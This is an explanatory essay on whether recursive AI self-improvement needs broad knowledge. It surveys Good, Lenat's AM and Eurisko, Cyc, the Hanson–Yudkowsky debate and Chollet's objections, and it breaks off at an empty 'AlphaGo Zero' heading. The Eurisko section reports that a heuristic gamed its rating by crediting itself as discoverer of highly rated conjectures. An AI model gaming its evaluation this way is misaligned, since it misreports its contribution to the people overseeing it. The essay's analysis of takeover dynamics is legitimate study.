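# Whether an intelligence explosion needs broad knowledge, and whether selectivity would stop it

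## The self-improvement loop and where knowledge enters it

An intelligence explosion is a proposed process in which AI systems build better AI systems, with progress accelerating as they do. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, that Good left implicit the repetition of this step, in which each machine builds a successor that is better at building machines. Ord calls this recursive self-improvement. He uses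 the term for everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops that fizzle out rather than explode.

Good's definition assumes the machine's breadth. If it surpasses everyone at everything, then it also surpasses them at designing machines. But machine design is the only activity the argument uses, and the definition leaves open whether a machine could excel at that while knowing little about most other things. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, makes the same assumption explicitly. Its one absolute prerequisite is a system intelligent enough to understand its own design. An "artificial general intelligence" meets this prerequisite more or less by definition, since "general" means having all the forms of intelligence that people have.

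Neither definition includes an estimate of the resources that broad knowledge would require, but Good did consider the question. He expected the first such machine to be a large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. It would need ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which computers of the early 1960s could already store. He thought the hard part was recalling the right memory at the right moment. He also thought a mind has to economise on storage, partly by discarding information. If people can word each proposition in a hundred ways (he admitted the hundred was a guess), a machine that stores meanings instead of wordings needs a hundredth of the storage for the propositions and a ten-thousandth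 for the links between pairs of them.

### How a model comes to know things

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Their training has two main parts. In pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts its parameters to predict each token from those before it. Most of its knowledge about the world comes from this text, which people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best where a computer can do the scoring, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the AI publication Transformer, compares the environments where models practise these tasks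 to videogames, which a model can replay very quickly to find out what raises its score.

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a trained model, and people who argue about self-improvement often slide from one to the other. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, write the relation as

h = A(B, E)

Here E is the experience, or data; A is the learning system; h is the learned policy, here the trained model; and B is the inductive bias, the system's built-in preferences among policies that fit the same data. A project can improve h by improving E alone. Pu and colleagues reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a system that improves B by itself and also revises the procedure that does the improving. Ord uses the term much more loosely, so two writers can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has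 begun even if they agree on all the facts.

Learning algorithms transfer between subjects far better than trained models do. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), gives the example of AlphaZero, the game-playing program. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm that produced it can master either game. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was first used to process text but also works for images, sound and robot control.

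Generalisation is how well something learned in one setting works in another. The chess network, for example, generalises poorly to Go. Sample efficiency is how little data a system needs to learn a skill. Transformer points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more. Davidson suspects that poor generalisation and poor sample efficiency are intertwined, since both show up as poor performance wherever data is scarce.

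### One turn of the loop

"Self-improvement" covers several different activities. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists systems that revise a single answer, systems that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. An intelligence explosion depends mostly on the last of these. Pu and colleagues divide the self-improvement loop into four stages, and *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which automates the later training of an existing model, divides it into seven. Five steps are enough to show where knowledge enters. A person or an AI system proposes a change, runs experiments, trains a successor, tests it, and hands over the work.

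*No Second Run* (2026), from a team at SII and Xinxu AI, is the most detailed public account of such a loop at the pretraining stage. The team trained a language model, 801-30B-A3B, from scratch in three months, with AI agents doing much of the diagnosis and data work. This is a partial case of the loop, because the improvement was in the whole project, including its staff, and the finished model did not take over building its successor.

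Proposing a change takes knowledge of what others have tried, what failed, and why. A model learns much of this in pretraining, from published papers, code and tutorials. It learns much less of what researchers call taste, the sense of which idea is worth the next month of work. Davidson notes that data showing good coding is abundant but data showing good research judgement is not. The AI developer Anthropic made a similar distinction in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reporting that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing what to aim at.

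A good proposal also needs local knowledge that no public text contains. During one trial run in *No Second Run*, the agents noticed odd readings in a few layers of the network. They searched more than 130 versions of the training code and 106 settings fields, and traced the fault to a change in one penalty term and its interaction with the optimiser, the routine that updates the parameters. The data, infrastructure, training and evaluation teams each held a different part of the evidence. The paper concludes that the bottleneck in such a project shifts from computing power to institutional memory.

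Running experiments is closer to ordinary engineering, since it involves writing code, finding bugs and keeping a cluster of machines busy. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, ranks these tasks below coming up with ideas, which it ranks below setting strategy. Models learn this lower-ranked work from the large amount of code people have written and from automatically scored practice tasks, which is one reason AI took it over early.

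The work of giving a model wide knowledge comes when the successor is trained. Before the main training run, the 801-30B-A3B team built six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, which turned web pages, documents and code into 1,053 separate collections. Training then used 11.8 trillion tokens. Much of that material came from people, but some was synthetic data, which is made by AI systems. The team had AI agents work through 220,000 executable pull requests (proposed changes to software, packaged so that a computer can run them) and kept more than 100 billion tokens of verified work records. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* includes synthetic data in its loop. When the system finds a gap in the model's abilities, it either generates the missing examples or downloads a public dataset.

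Synthetic data can train unwanted behavior into a model. One trial model, given only a heading that announced a new example, generated nearly identical division problems without stopping. The agents traced this to a synthetic-data pipeline whose prompts were too similar.

Testing requires someone to know what "better" means. A test suite is enough to judge a sorting routine, but the team found that the obvious scores were misleading for a half-trained language model. They ranked 13 snapshots of the main run by their raw test results, then gave each snapshot the same short course of further training and ranked them again. The first-place snapshot dropped to third, and the sixth rose to first. The team did this further training only once per snapshot, so small differences between neighbours mean little, but the raw scores were also nearly flat over a stretch in which the scores after further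 training kept rising. Success is even harder to judge for skills that people exercise outside a computer. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that knowledge of what counts as success often comes only from use in the world, from customers, voters and prototypes that crash.

At the last step the successor starts doing the research that produced it, so it needs knowledge of the techniques it is built on. Today's models have good knowledge of the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI invented last week has no such literature, and Davidson points out that adding one write-up to the next model's training data will not help much while models learn so inefficiently. He calls the resulting loss of ability a paradigm tax. The successor can generate a varied literature of its own, but that takes computation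 and lengthens each trip round the loop, whose duration Ord calls the generation time.

### Breadth and selectivity

"Broad knowledge" can mean the number of subjects a system has learned from, the number it knows about, or the amount of different knowledge it consults on a single problem. A system can easily have one kind of breadth without the others. A model may read about a subject and retain little of it, or retain a great deal and fail to use it, which was Good's worry about recall. A system can also consult material it never learned, as the agents did when they searched the project's logs. Learning from many subjects uses data and training time, knowing about them uses storage, and consulting them uses computation on every problem.

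Selectivity, meaning leaving out part of what a system could learn or process, has varieties too, and they carry quite different risks.

Builders can choose the training data. When the trial models began producing advertisements, the 801 team traced them to adverts and poor web pages in the training text and filtered the data more strictly. After a trillion tokens of training in each run, the average score on 22 tests was 47.78 in the first trial, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The training settings changed along with the data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of filtering.

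A system can choose what to process at a given moment. The 801 model is a mixture of experts with about 30 billion parameters. A small router sends each token to a few sub-networks, so only about 3 billion parameters are used for that token. Such a model can know many subjects without using all its parameters at once. Good, who wrote about a "great waste" in leaving most of a machine's components idle, might have objected to this design. The routing is also hard to tune. In the first trial, a strong penalty kept the load nearly equal across sub-networks, which the team feared left them too little room to specialise. In the second, the load became badly uneven in some layers.

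Developers can also aim at a narrow set of skills. Reed says the AI industry once pursued general intelligence but has converged on coding and AI research, expecting everything else to follow. This kind of selectivity bears most directly on an intelligence explosion because it can leave out whole subjects, while filtering out adverts leaves a model's range of subjects mostly intact.

### The argument in numbered form

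Put together, the worry about knowledge and self-improvement runs as follows.

1. Improving AI draws on wide knowledge.
2. Wide knowledge is slow or costly to acquire and to process.
3. A system that learns or processes selectively avoids that cost, but lacks something the loop needs.
4. So the loop is either slow, because the system takes on the breadth, or it stalls, because the system leaves the breadth out.

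The parts of this argument come from different people, and no one author defends it in this form. Reed supplies much of the support for premises 1 and 2. He told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills, from designing experiments to running computing clusters "the size of small cities", and that each takes real experience to learn. Douglas Lenat drew a related lesson in the 1980s from Eurisko, his program that revised its own rules. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a web page that collects standard objections, already lists the complaint behind premise 2, that intelligence needs experience and that experience limits speed. Premise 3 has the fewest explicit defenders. Reed comes closest to defending it when he holds that an AI improving itself in isolation would get better at tests and only appear to approach superintelligence.

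The argument works only if "wide" means the same thing throughout, which is not obvious. The search for the faulty penalty term supports premise 1 when "wide" describes the knowledge consulted on one problem, but all of that knowledge concerned a single training project. The expense in premise 2 depends mainly on the number of subjects learned from. Someone could accept both premises and still doubt that an AI researcher needs to have read about unrelated subjects such as medieval history.

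Later writers have responded to different parts of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered the AI researcher François Chollet's case against an explosion in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), rejects premise 1. He holds that a sufficiently general ability to learn is enough, and that knowledge of particular subjects can follow. Those who expect AI research to be the first field that AI automates reject premise 3, since on their view a system aimed narrowly at that field has everything the loop requires. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought such a system might still need costly new data before it was much use in other fields. Reed accepts the premises and the slow branch of the conclusion, in which superintelligence comes through years of deployment across the economy.

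Davidson accepts that current systems need a great deal of data but denies that this will last, so he rejects premise 2 as a permanent truth. He also objects to the conclusion, because a loop can be slower than expected at every step and still speed up from one step to the next. If missing knowledge makes every step take 50% longer, a process that would have accelerated without the delay still accelerates. In growth models, whether it would have accelerated depends on a quantity called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

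## The case that self-improvement needs broad knowledge

The premise that improving AI takes broad knowledge owes much to two programs that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. Both made discoveries for a while and then slowed down. Lenat concluded that they had too little knowledge to keep making discoveries, and he spent the next four decades building a system that would have enough.

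### AM and Eurisko

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes AM, a program designed to find interesting mathematics. It started with about 100 simple concepts, mainly from set theory, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and rated each one by the reasons for doing it. It worked on the highest-rated task by applying the relevant heuristics, which produced new examples, concepts and tasks.

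Each concept was a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. AM could generalise "set of sets", for instance, by replacing "set" with "list" in the test. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructed how such changes led to AM's best-known results. AM loosened its test for whether two lists were equal into a test for whether they were the same length. A heuristic then replaced every item on a list with the same token, so all lists of five items became identical. Lenat looked at these rows of tokens and named them numbers. AM later found that some, but not most, factorisations of numbers were pairs, and it reached the primes by looking for numbers that factor this way. When it restricted addition to primes, it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

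Then the good results became rare. AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing a piece of a long definition usually produced nonsense. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, came to think that AM's subject had been a lucky choice, because common mathematical functions are so short in Lisp that a small change to one often gives another useful function. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, instead attributed AM's limit to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. It still had only its original rules when it reached number theory.

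Lenat began Eurisko in 1976 to try to remove that limit. It treated each heuristic as a concept, so heuristics could test and modify other heuristics. In one case, because a heuristic had succeeded many times, another led Eurisko to generalise it by changing an AND to an OR in its conditions. Eurisko then considered the new version more often, but it was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, a ban on replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

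Getting this far took about six years. At first each heuristic was two large blocks of Lisp, and modifying them gave terrible results. Lenat gradually split the blocks into dozens of small labelled parts, cutting the average piece from 60 lines to three, and the same kinds of modification began to work again.

Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament for the science-fiction wargame Traveller. Each entrant designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat typed in 146 concepts about the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. After some 1,300 hours of computer time, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical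 tournament battle, this fleet lost about 50 ships but destroyed all twenty of its opponent's. Eurisko won the American national tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 with a very different fleet after the organisers changed the rules.

Each morning Lenat went through Eurisko's work from the night before, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. The journalist George Johnson also mentions Lenat's help, though he credits Eurisko with discovering its own design principles. Eurisko is a poor guide to how fast an unassisted self-improvement loop would run, because Lenat did much of the judging.

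The victory also complicates the case for broad knowledge. Eurisko won by exploiting loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko gave ships that needed a crew of 99 a crew of 101, which left 100 after a hit. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, since it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. He recommended giving such programs subjects that people had barely explored and that a computer could simulate. Eurisko did worse in elementary mathematics, which people had already explored well. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 useful heuristics, but it found no powerful new rule for set theory or number theory.

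Eurisko had the least success at modifying itself. Lenat had written its control procedure in a form it could modify, but its modifications always introduced bugs. One new heuristic reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the discoverers of every highly rated conjecture. Lenat eventually had to protect some code from the rest of the system. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of exchanges on intelligence explosions, Yudkowsky says that Eurisko improved some of its rules for making rules, got a few more improvements from those, and then stopped improving.

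### Why the programs ran down

In 1983 Lenat thought the main lesson was that a discovery program needs a notation in which small changes to an idea give other sensible ideas. Four years later he had a different explanation, which he published with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement with hundreds of if-then rules). In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, expanded in 1991), they argue that AM and Eurisko had enough methods but too little to apply them to. They compare the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the trees. They call the general problem a "Catch 22", because a program that knows little to begin with is unlikely to learn a lot quickly. Without background knowledge, it has trouble telling which of its new generalisations will be useful.

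Haase explained AM's failure differently. If a program can combine only the concepts it started with, the number of possible new definitions is a polynomial in the number of starting concepts. With 100 concepts, an operation that takes two at a time has only 10,000 ordered pairs to try. If the program can also combine the new concepts it produces, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of passes. AM sometimes could not reuse its discoveries in this way. The heuristic that produced numbers could recognise only a few simple patterns in lists, and its own output had none of them, so it worked only once. On Haase's account, more facts would not have fixed this, because AM needed its discoveries in a form it could use. Davidson's paradigm tax is a similar worry that the successors of modern systems may not understand the techniques they inherit.

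Nobody settled the matter by experiment. A direct test would have been to give AM several times as much knowledge, leave its methods unchanged and measure how much longer it kept going. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because no follow-up studies had established why it succeeded or failed. The Catch 22 may well be true, but AM and Eurisko are weak evidence for it.

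### The Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum had better evidence for a more modest claim. Their Knowledge Principle is that a system performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". By knowledge they mean facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb about the subject. Their main example is Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In one typical problem, Dendral had to find every way of connecting 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom.

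| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left | Reduction at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Topology, the limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
| Valences, the number of bonds each atom forms | 14,715,814 | 2.9 times |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 | 11.5 times |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 times |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 | about 1.07 million times |

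They suggest that someone who wanted to speed up a blind search by a factor of 43 million could wait until about 1995 and build a machine with 43 million processors. But in 1965 it was already possible to ask chemists how they avoided the search and write down the answer.

Some steps narrowed the candidates far more than others. First principles removed about a sixth of the remaining candidates, while the rules for one specialised technique, NMR, removed all but one. These figures depend on the order of the steps, and the NMR rules also need a new measurement of the sample, so the narrowing isn't due to stored knowledge alone. Still, the example is good evidence that knowledge can replace an enormous amount of computation.

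But all of that knowledge was about chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimate that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that doubling the number takes a program most of the way to expertise. After that, each additional rule about the task helps less. If only the Knowledge Principle mattered, an AI that designed AI could learn AI design thoroughly and ignore every other subject.

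They therefore need a further claim, the Breadth Hypothesis, to get from knowledge to breadth. They argue that in unexpected situations, when specialised knowledge runs out, a problem solver often has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then experience of the same company's other products, then a rough comparison with water pipes and leaks, and finally the memory of a car that wouldn't start. Expert systems had no such knowledge to fall back on, so a program for diagnosing skin disease, told about a ten-year-old car with reddish spots, might conclude that the car had measles.

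The hypothesis is relevant to self-improvement because research is full of unexpected situations. Lenat and Feigenbaum add that how close a subject is to the problem is an imperfect guide to whether knowledge of it will help, so leaving subjects out in advance is risky. But they were less sure of the hypothesis than of the Knowledge Principle, and said they would have called it a principle too if the evidence had been as good. They also noted that analogy helps most when problems are moderately new. A problem unlike anything people have met before has no close parallel in other subjects, such as medicine or plumbing.

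They estimated how much a system could leave out. If useful analogies are spread evenly across everything that people commonly know, a system with 30% of that knowledge would have a 30% chance of already knowing any particular analogy it needed. They thought a system should have between 20% and 50%, but admitted that they had assumed the even spread for lack of data. The assumption matters a great deal for selectivity, because if the analogies that help AI research come mostly from, say, mathematics, physics and neuroscience, a system that studied those subjects would lose little by omitting the others.

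### Learning faster by knowing more

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that rapid progress was possible despite the need for knowledge. They drew three curves showing how the speed at which a system gains knowledge depends on how much it already has. When people enter facts by hand, the speed stays roughly constant. Learning from text and conversation starts slowly, because the system must first understand language, but later overtakes hand entry. Discovery is extremely slow for a system that has little knowledge but speeds up as it gains more. They placed AM, Eurisko and every other program written by then at the far left, where the discovery curve is almost flat.

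Somewhere to the right is a point they label F, the frontier of what humanity knows. Hand entry and reading both stop there, because nobody is left to supply the next fact, and the system has to rely on discovery. If K is the amount it knows and g(K) is its speed of discovery at that level, then

dK/dt = g(K)

If g rises in proportion to K, knowledge grows exponentially. If g falls as the easier discoveries run out, growth slows however broad the system is. Lenat and Feigenbaum didn't know which way the curve would bend past F, and thought people would find out only when a program got there. They do not discuss an intelligence explosion by name, but the rising curve would closely resemble one. On their account, a system needs broad knowledge before it can accelerate, but having it does not guarantee that the acceleration will last.

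They planned to reach the steep part in three stages. People would first enter just under a million frames, each a record of one concept, which would take about 200 person-years and $50 million over a decade. The system would then spend roughly another decade learning, mainly by reading, and after that it would do research. The figure of a million came from several rough counts. In one, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, supposed that people store four long-term memories an hour, which comes to 800,000 over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. This is well below the ten million statements that Good allowed for a lifetime, and it made acquiring broad knowledge look like a large but ordinary engineering project.

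### Hanson's case for content

The economist Robin Hanson used Lenat's diagnosis in his debate with Yudkowsky, which began on their shared blog in 2008. Hanson distinguishes a mind's content, the many specific things it knows, from its architecture, the few general features of its design. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) rejects a scenario in which one team finds a powerful insight into thinking in general and builds an AI around it. The AI then finds further insights faster than all the other teams together, rebuilds itself around each one, and within weeks goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world combined. This would require several large architectural insights that nobody has found yet, and Hanson thinks such insights are rare.

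His main reason is the economic history of innovation, in which most of the value has come from many small improvements. The more widely useful an innovation is, the rarer it is and the more small supporting innovations it tends to need. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so he expects it to improve in the same way.

Hanson's best example, in his debate with Yudkowsky, is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had the right ideas years before almost everyone else and a plan for compounding them, yet it never became extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He argues that useful tools also need thousands of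 small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He later compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, and which nobody could redesign all at once from a theory.

Hanson explains human dominance the same way. He thinks people outcompeted chimpanzees mainly because language let them accumulate and pass on what they learned, and only slightly because their brains were better designed. He also thinks that anyone who admires Eurisko, as Yudkowsky does, should take seriously the lesson its author drew from it. Yudkowsky replies that a good enough learner will acquire the knowledge for itself.

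The historical evidence is strong on how people have innovated, but it is a weaker guide to how fast an AI could. A commenter on Hanson's 2011 post pointed out that the first AI to surpass the best human researcher might have ten or a hundred times as many insights a week. Small insights would then add up quickly even if no large one existed. Hanson's partial answer is that innovations come from many different users and builders, whose experience one fast researcher lacks. How much that matters depends on whether improvements to AI can be tested inside a laboratory.

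Hanson also concludes only that one small system is very unlikely to outgrow everyone else in a few weeks. He still expects superintelligent machines to exist, with most of their ability coming from vast content and computing power. Everything he says about content is compatible with a broad acceleration in which many companies and AI systems supply one another with improvements.

### Cyc and the language models

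Lenat's diagnosis led him to build a knowledge base called Cyc, which he began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author had assumed readers already knew. One such assumption was that if a factory consumes coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must be worth less than the metal.

Under the 1987 plan, Cyc should have been learning mainly by reading from the mid-1990s onward. It eventually held some 30 million assertions, after about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, ten times the planned labour and four times the planned money. The plan called for a million frames, but a frame can contain many assertions, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Cyc's learning never took off. Hanson conceded in 2011 that it "still doesn't learn fast", and suggested that it had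 too little content, or the wrong content or format.

Blaming Cyc's failure on too little content is a weak defence, because the same excuse could be made at any size. The format of its entries is a more plausible cause. Yudkowsky had argued that most of them were labels with English names and that the program had no real grasp of what they referred to. If he was right, Cyc didn't test the Breadth Hypothesis, because it never had broad knowledge. Its failure instead showed that people couldn't supply such knowledge by writing it out as explicit statements.

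Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that learning would not be an effective way to build the initial store of knowledge, and they included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of vain hopes. In 2008, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents if Lenat was anywhere near right about the value of knowing a lot. Language models instead acquired broad knowledge by learning from ordinary text. In three months, the 801 team gave a model a far wider range of knowledge than Cyc's staff had entered in decades.

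This history supports the part of the thesis about content. The systems that became useful across many kinds of work, including AI research, had absorbed an enormous amount of human knowledge. Pretraining also usually comes before reinforcement learning, which fits the Catch 22, because a network without pretraining would almost never produce a program or a proof good enough to reward. The history partly supports Hanson too. He wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and neural networks were an old method.

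The same history undermines Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that existing methods were good enough. They thought intelligence required no sophisticated new control structure because knowledge was the bottleneck, but researchers got past that bottleneck with better learning algorithms and much more computation. The Transformer, a general design that can learn about almost any subject, is closer to what Yudkowsky expected from architecture than to anything in Cyc. But it did not come from one small system redesigning itself, and it needed a huge amount of human writing to become useful.

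The premise that broad knowledge is slow and costly to acquire also looks weaker than it did in 1987. A general learning algorithm can learn medicine, law and medieval history in the same training run as computer science. Pretraining is still expensive, but it doesn't take a decade, and it covers most of what people have written down. It helps much less with the unwritten judgement that Reed and Davidson emphasise, or with anything beyond Lenat and Feigenbaum's frontier.

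The success of broad models also does not prove that an AI researcher needs breadth. Developers increased the range and quantity of the data, the size of the networks and the computation more or less together, so we cannot tell from the result how much each contributed. A model trained on many subjects may do good AI research because it learned chemistry and history, or because it was trained on a lot of code and mathematics and learned the rest along the way.

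## The case that a general learning method is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes that an AI able to redesign AI must be given its knowledge in advance or take long to collect it, though he can grant that it must know a great deal. In a 2008 post quoted in Issawiki's *Architecture*, he said that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights". He counts general know-how, such as knowing to look for causal structure in one's surroundings, as architecture. His example is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. It works the same way for diseases as for engine faults, so a system that has it doesn't need a new idea for each subject.

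Even if minds need vast content, as Hanson claims, a general learning method could still be enough. For Hanson's objection to succeed, Yudkowsky said in their 2011 debate, "There has to be no master trick to learning or producing content." A mind may need millions of facts, but if one procedure can gather them all, its designer only has to find that procedure.

Issawiki distinguishes between the program that someone writes and what that program learns. The program can be short even if what it learns is enormous and full of messy detail. This distinction narrows the dispute, since Hanson may be right about the trained model and Yudkowsky about the learning algorithm. They would still disagree about how much a designer must put in before learning starts.

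Hanson thinks human babies get a lot of help with learning, because they inherit information about what to pay attention to and adults then teach them. But the inheritance can't be very large. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay hosted by Wellesley College, estimates that the human genome contains about 700 megabytes of raw information, which also has to cover the rest of human biology. A small language model with 8 billion parameters takes about 12 gigabytes to store. Genes therefore can't hold anything like a pretrained model's knowledge, though they could hold a few hundred well-chosen instincts that make learning possible. The comparison also doesn't show how much a child needs from its teachers.

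### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the dispute as a question about returns: if a system works on improving its own thinking, how much better does it get at making the next improvement? He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k new neutrons, and a reaction grows only if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of by-products. If the reactor had reached the same k without the late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

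The speed of a feedback loop depends heavily on its generation time as well as its multiplier. In his exchanges with Hanson, Yudkowsky calls the speed at which output turns back into input "recursivity". He thinks recursivity helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

Yudkowsky also describes a case in which self-improvement soon stops producing meaningful gains. Suppose that w units of thought improve a system by only log(w), because good ideas become exponentially harder to find. Reinvesting the gain gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

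He takes human evolution as evidence against the idea that each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more searching. If it did, later gains should have taken far longer than earlier ones, but evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but a more careful one leads him to roughly the same conclusion. He also infers from the growth of hominid brains over the last few million years that extra brain tissue was bringing increasing returns, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too.

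People then invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could make all three kinds of change to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than humanity's.

The fossil record is evidence against very steep diminishing returns, at least over the range that evolution covered. It is weaker evidence about engineering, because steps that were easy for evolution may be hard for a designer, and vice versa. The last ten thousand years also fit Hanson's view at least as well as Yudkowsky's. People went from stone tools to computers while their brains hardly changed, as one would expect if the progress came mostly from accumulated knowledge.

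### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the creator of a popular software library for neural networks, based his argument in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) on that last point. He argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone cannot increase it indefinitely. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in an essay for MIRI, his research institute.

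Chollet begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He concludes that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for some problem. An octopus's brain is suited to living as an octopus, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive for long.

Yudkowsky replies with a rule for predicting coin tosses, due to Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability that the next toss is heads as

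(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 5/6 chance of heads. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is better for a coin with exactly that bias and worse for most others. Laplace's rule reaches about 73% for that coin within a couple of hundred tosses, and it can adapt equally well to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it can't recognise a strict alternation of heads and tails, which a person notices at once. Some learners are therefore more general than others in any universe that has patterns. The no-free-lunch theorem also averages over universes without patterns, so it has little bearing on ours.

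That answers the argument from the theorem, but in the same example Laplace's more general rule needs a couple of hundred tosses to learn what was built into the specialised rule. Yudkowsky accepts that every general learner needs some experience. He objects that Chollet has not shown that it needs a lot, and says an AI might need three days where a person needs three decades.

Chollet next cites feral children, who grow up outside human society and never properly acquire language or other human abilities. Yudkowsky compares this with the human visual cortex, which doesn't develop well without visual input. Brains didn't need to evolve the ability to wire themselves without light or company, because both were always available. Their dependence on the environment doesn't show that it contains most of the information, or that a designer couldn't build a mind that manages without such an environment.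 This is a fair point about possible minds, but all the minds known to have reached human level did so with a culture around them, so Chollet's evidence still has some weight.

Chollet's argument about civilisation is the part of the exchange most relevant to breadth. He writes that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and no writing, and would have achieved little by modern standards. In his view, billions of people, with their books, computers and accumulated science, will eventually build superhuman AI, and a single AI could not build its own successor, just as a single person could not.

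Yudkowsky thinks that people need a civilisation because their brains are small, they exchange ideas slowly through speech, and each newborn has to start again. As an example of one somewhat better brain outperforming many joined by slow communication, he cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Chollet notes that researchers work in ever narrower fields as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky puts this down to the same limits, since people can't copy what they know into one another's heads the way computers copy files.

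An AI could also read what civilisation has written, so Yudkowsky needs to claim only that it could acquire that knowledge quickly, not that it could do without it. Language models have since confirmed this for written knowledge, but not for unwritten research judgement.

Chollet's remaining argument is that even if the brain improves, other parts of the system will slow the self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers stayed the same, progress might be only 50 times faster.

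### AlphaGo Zero

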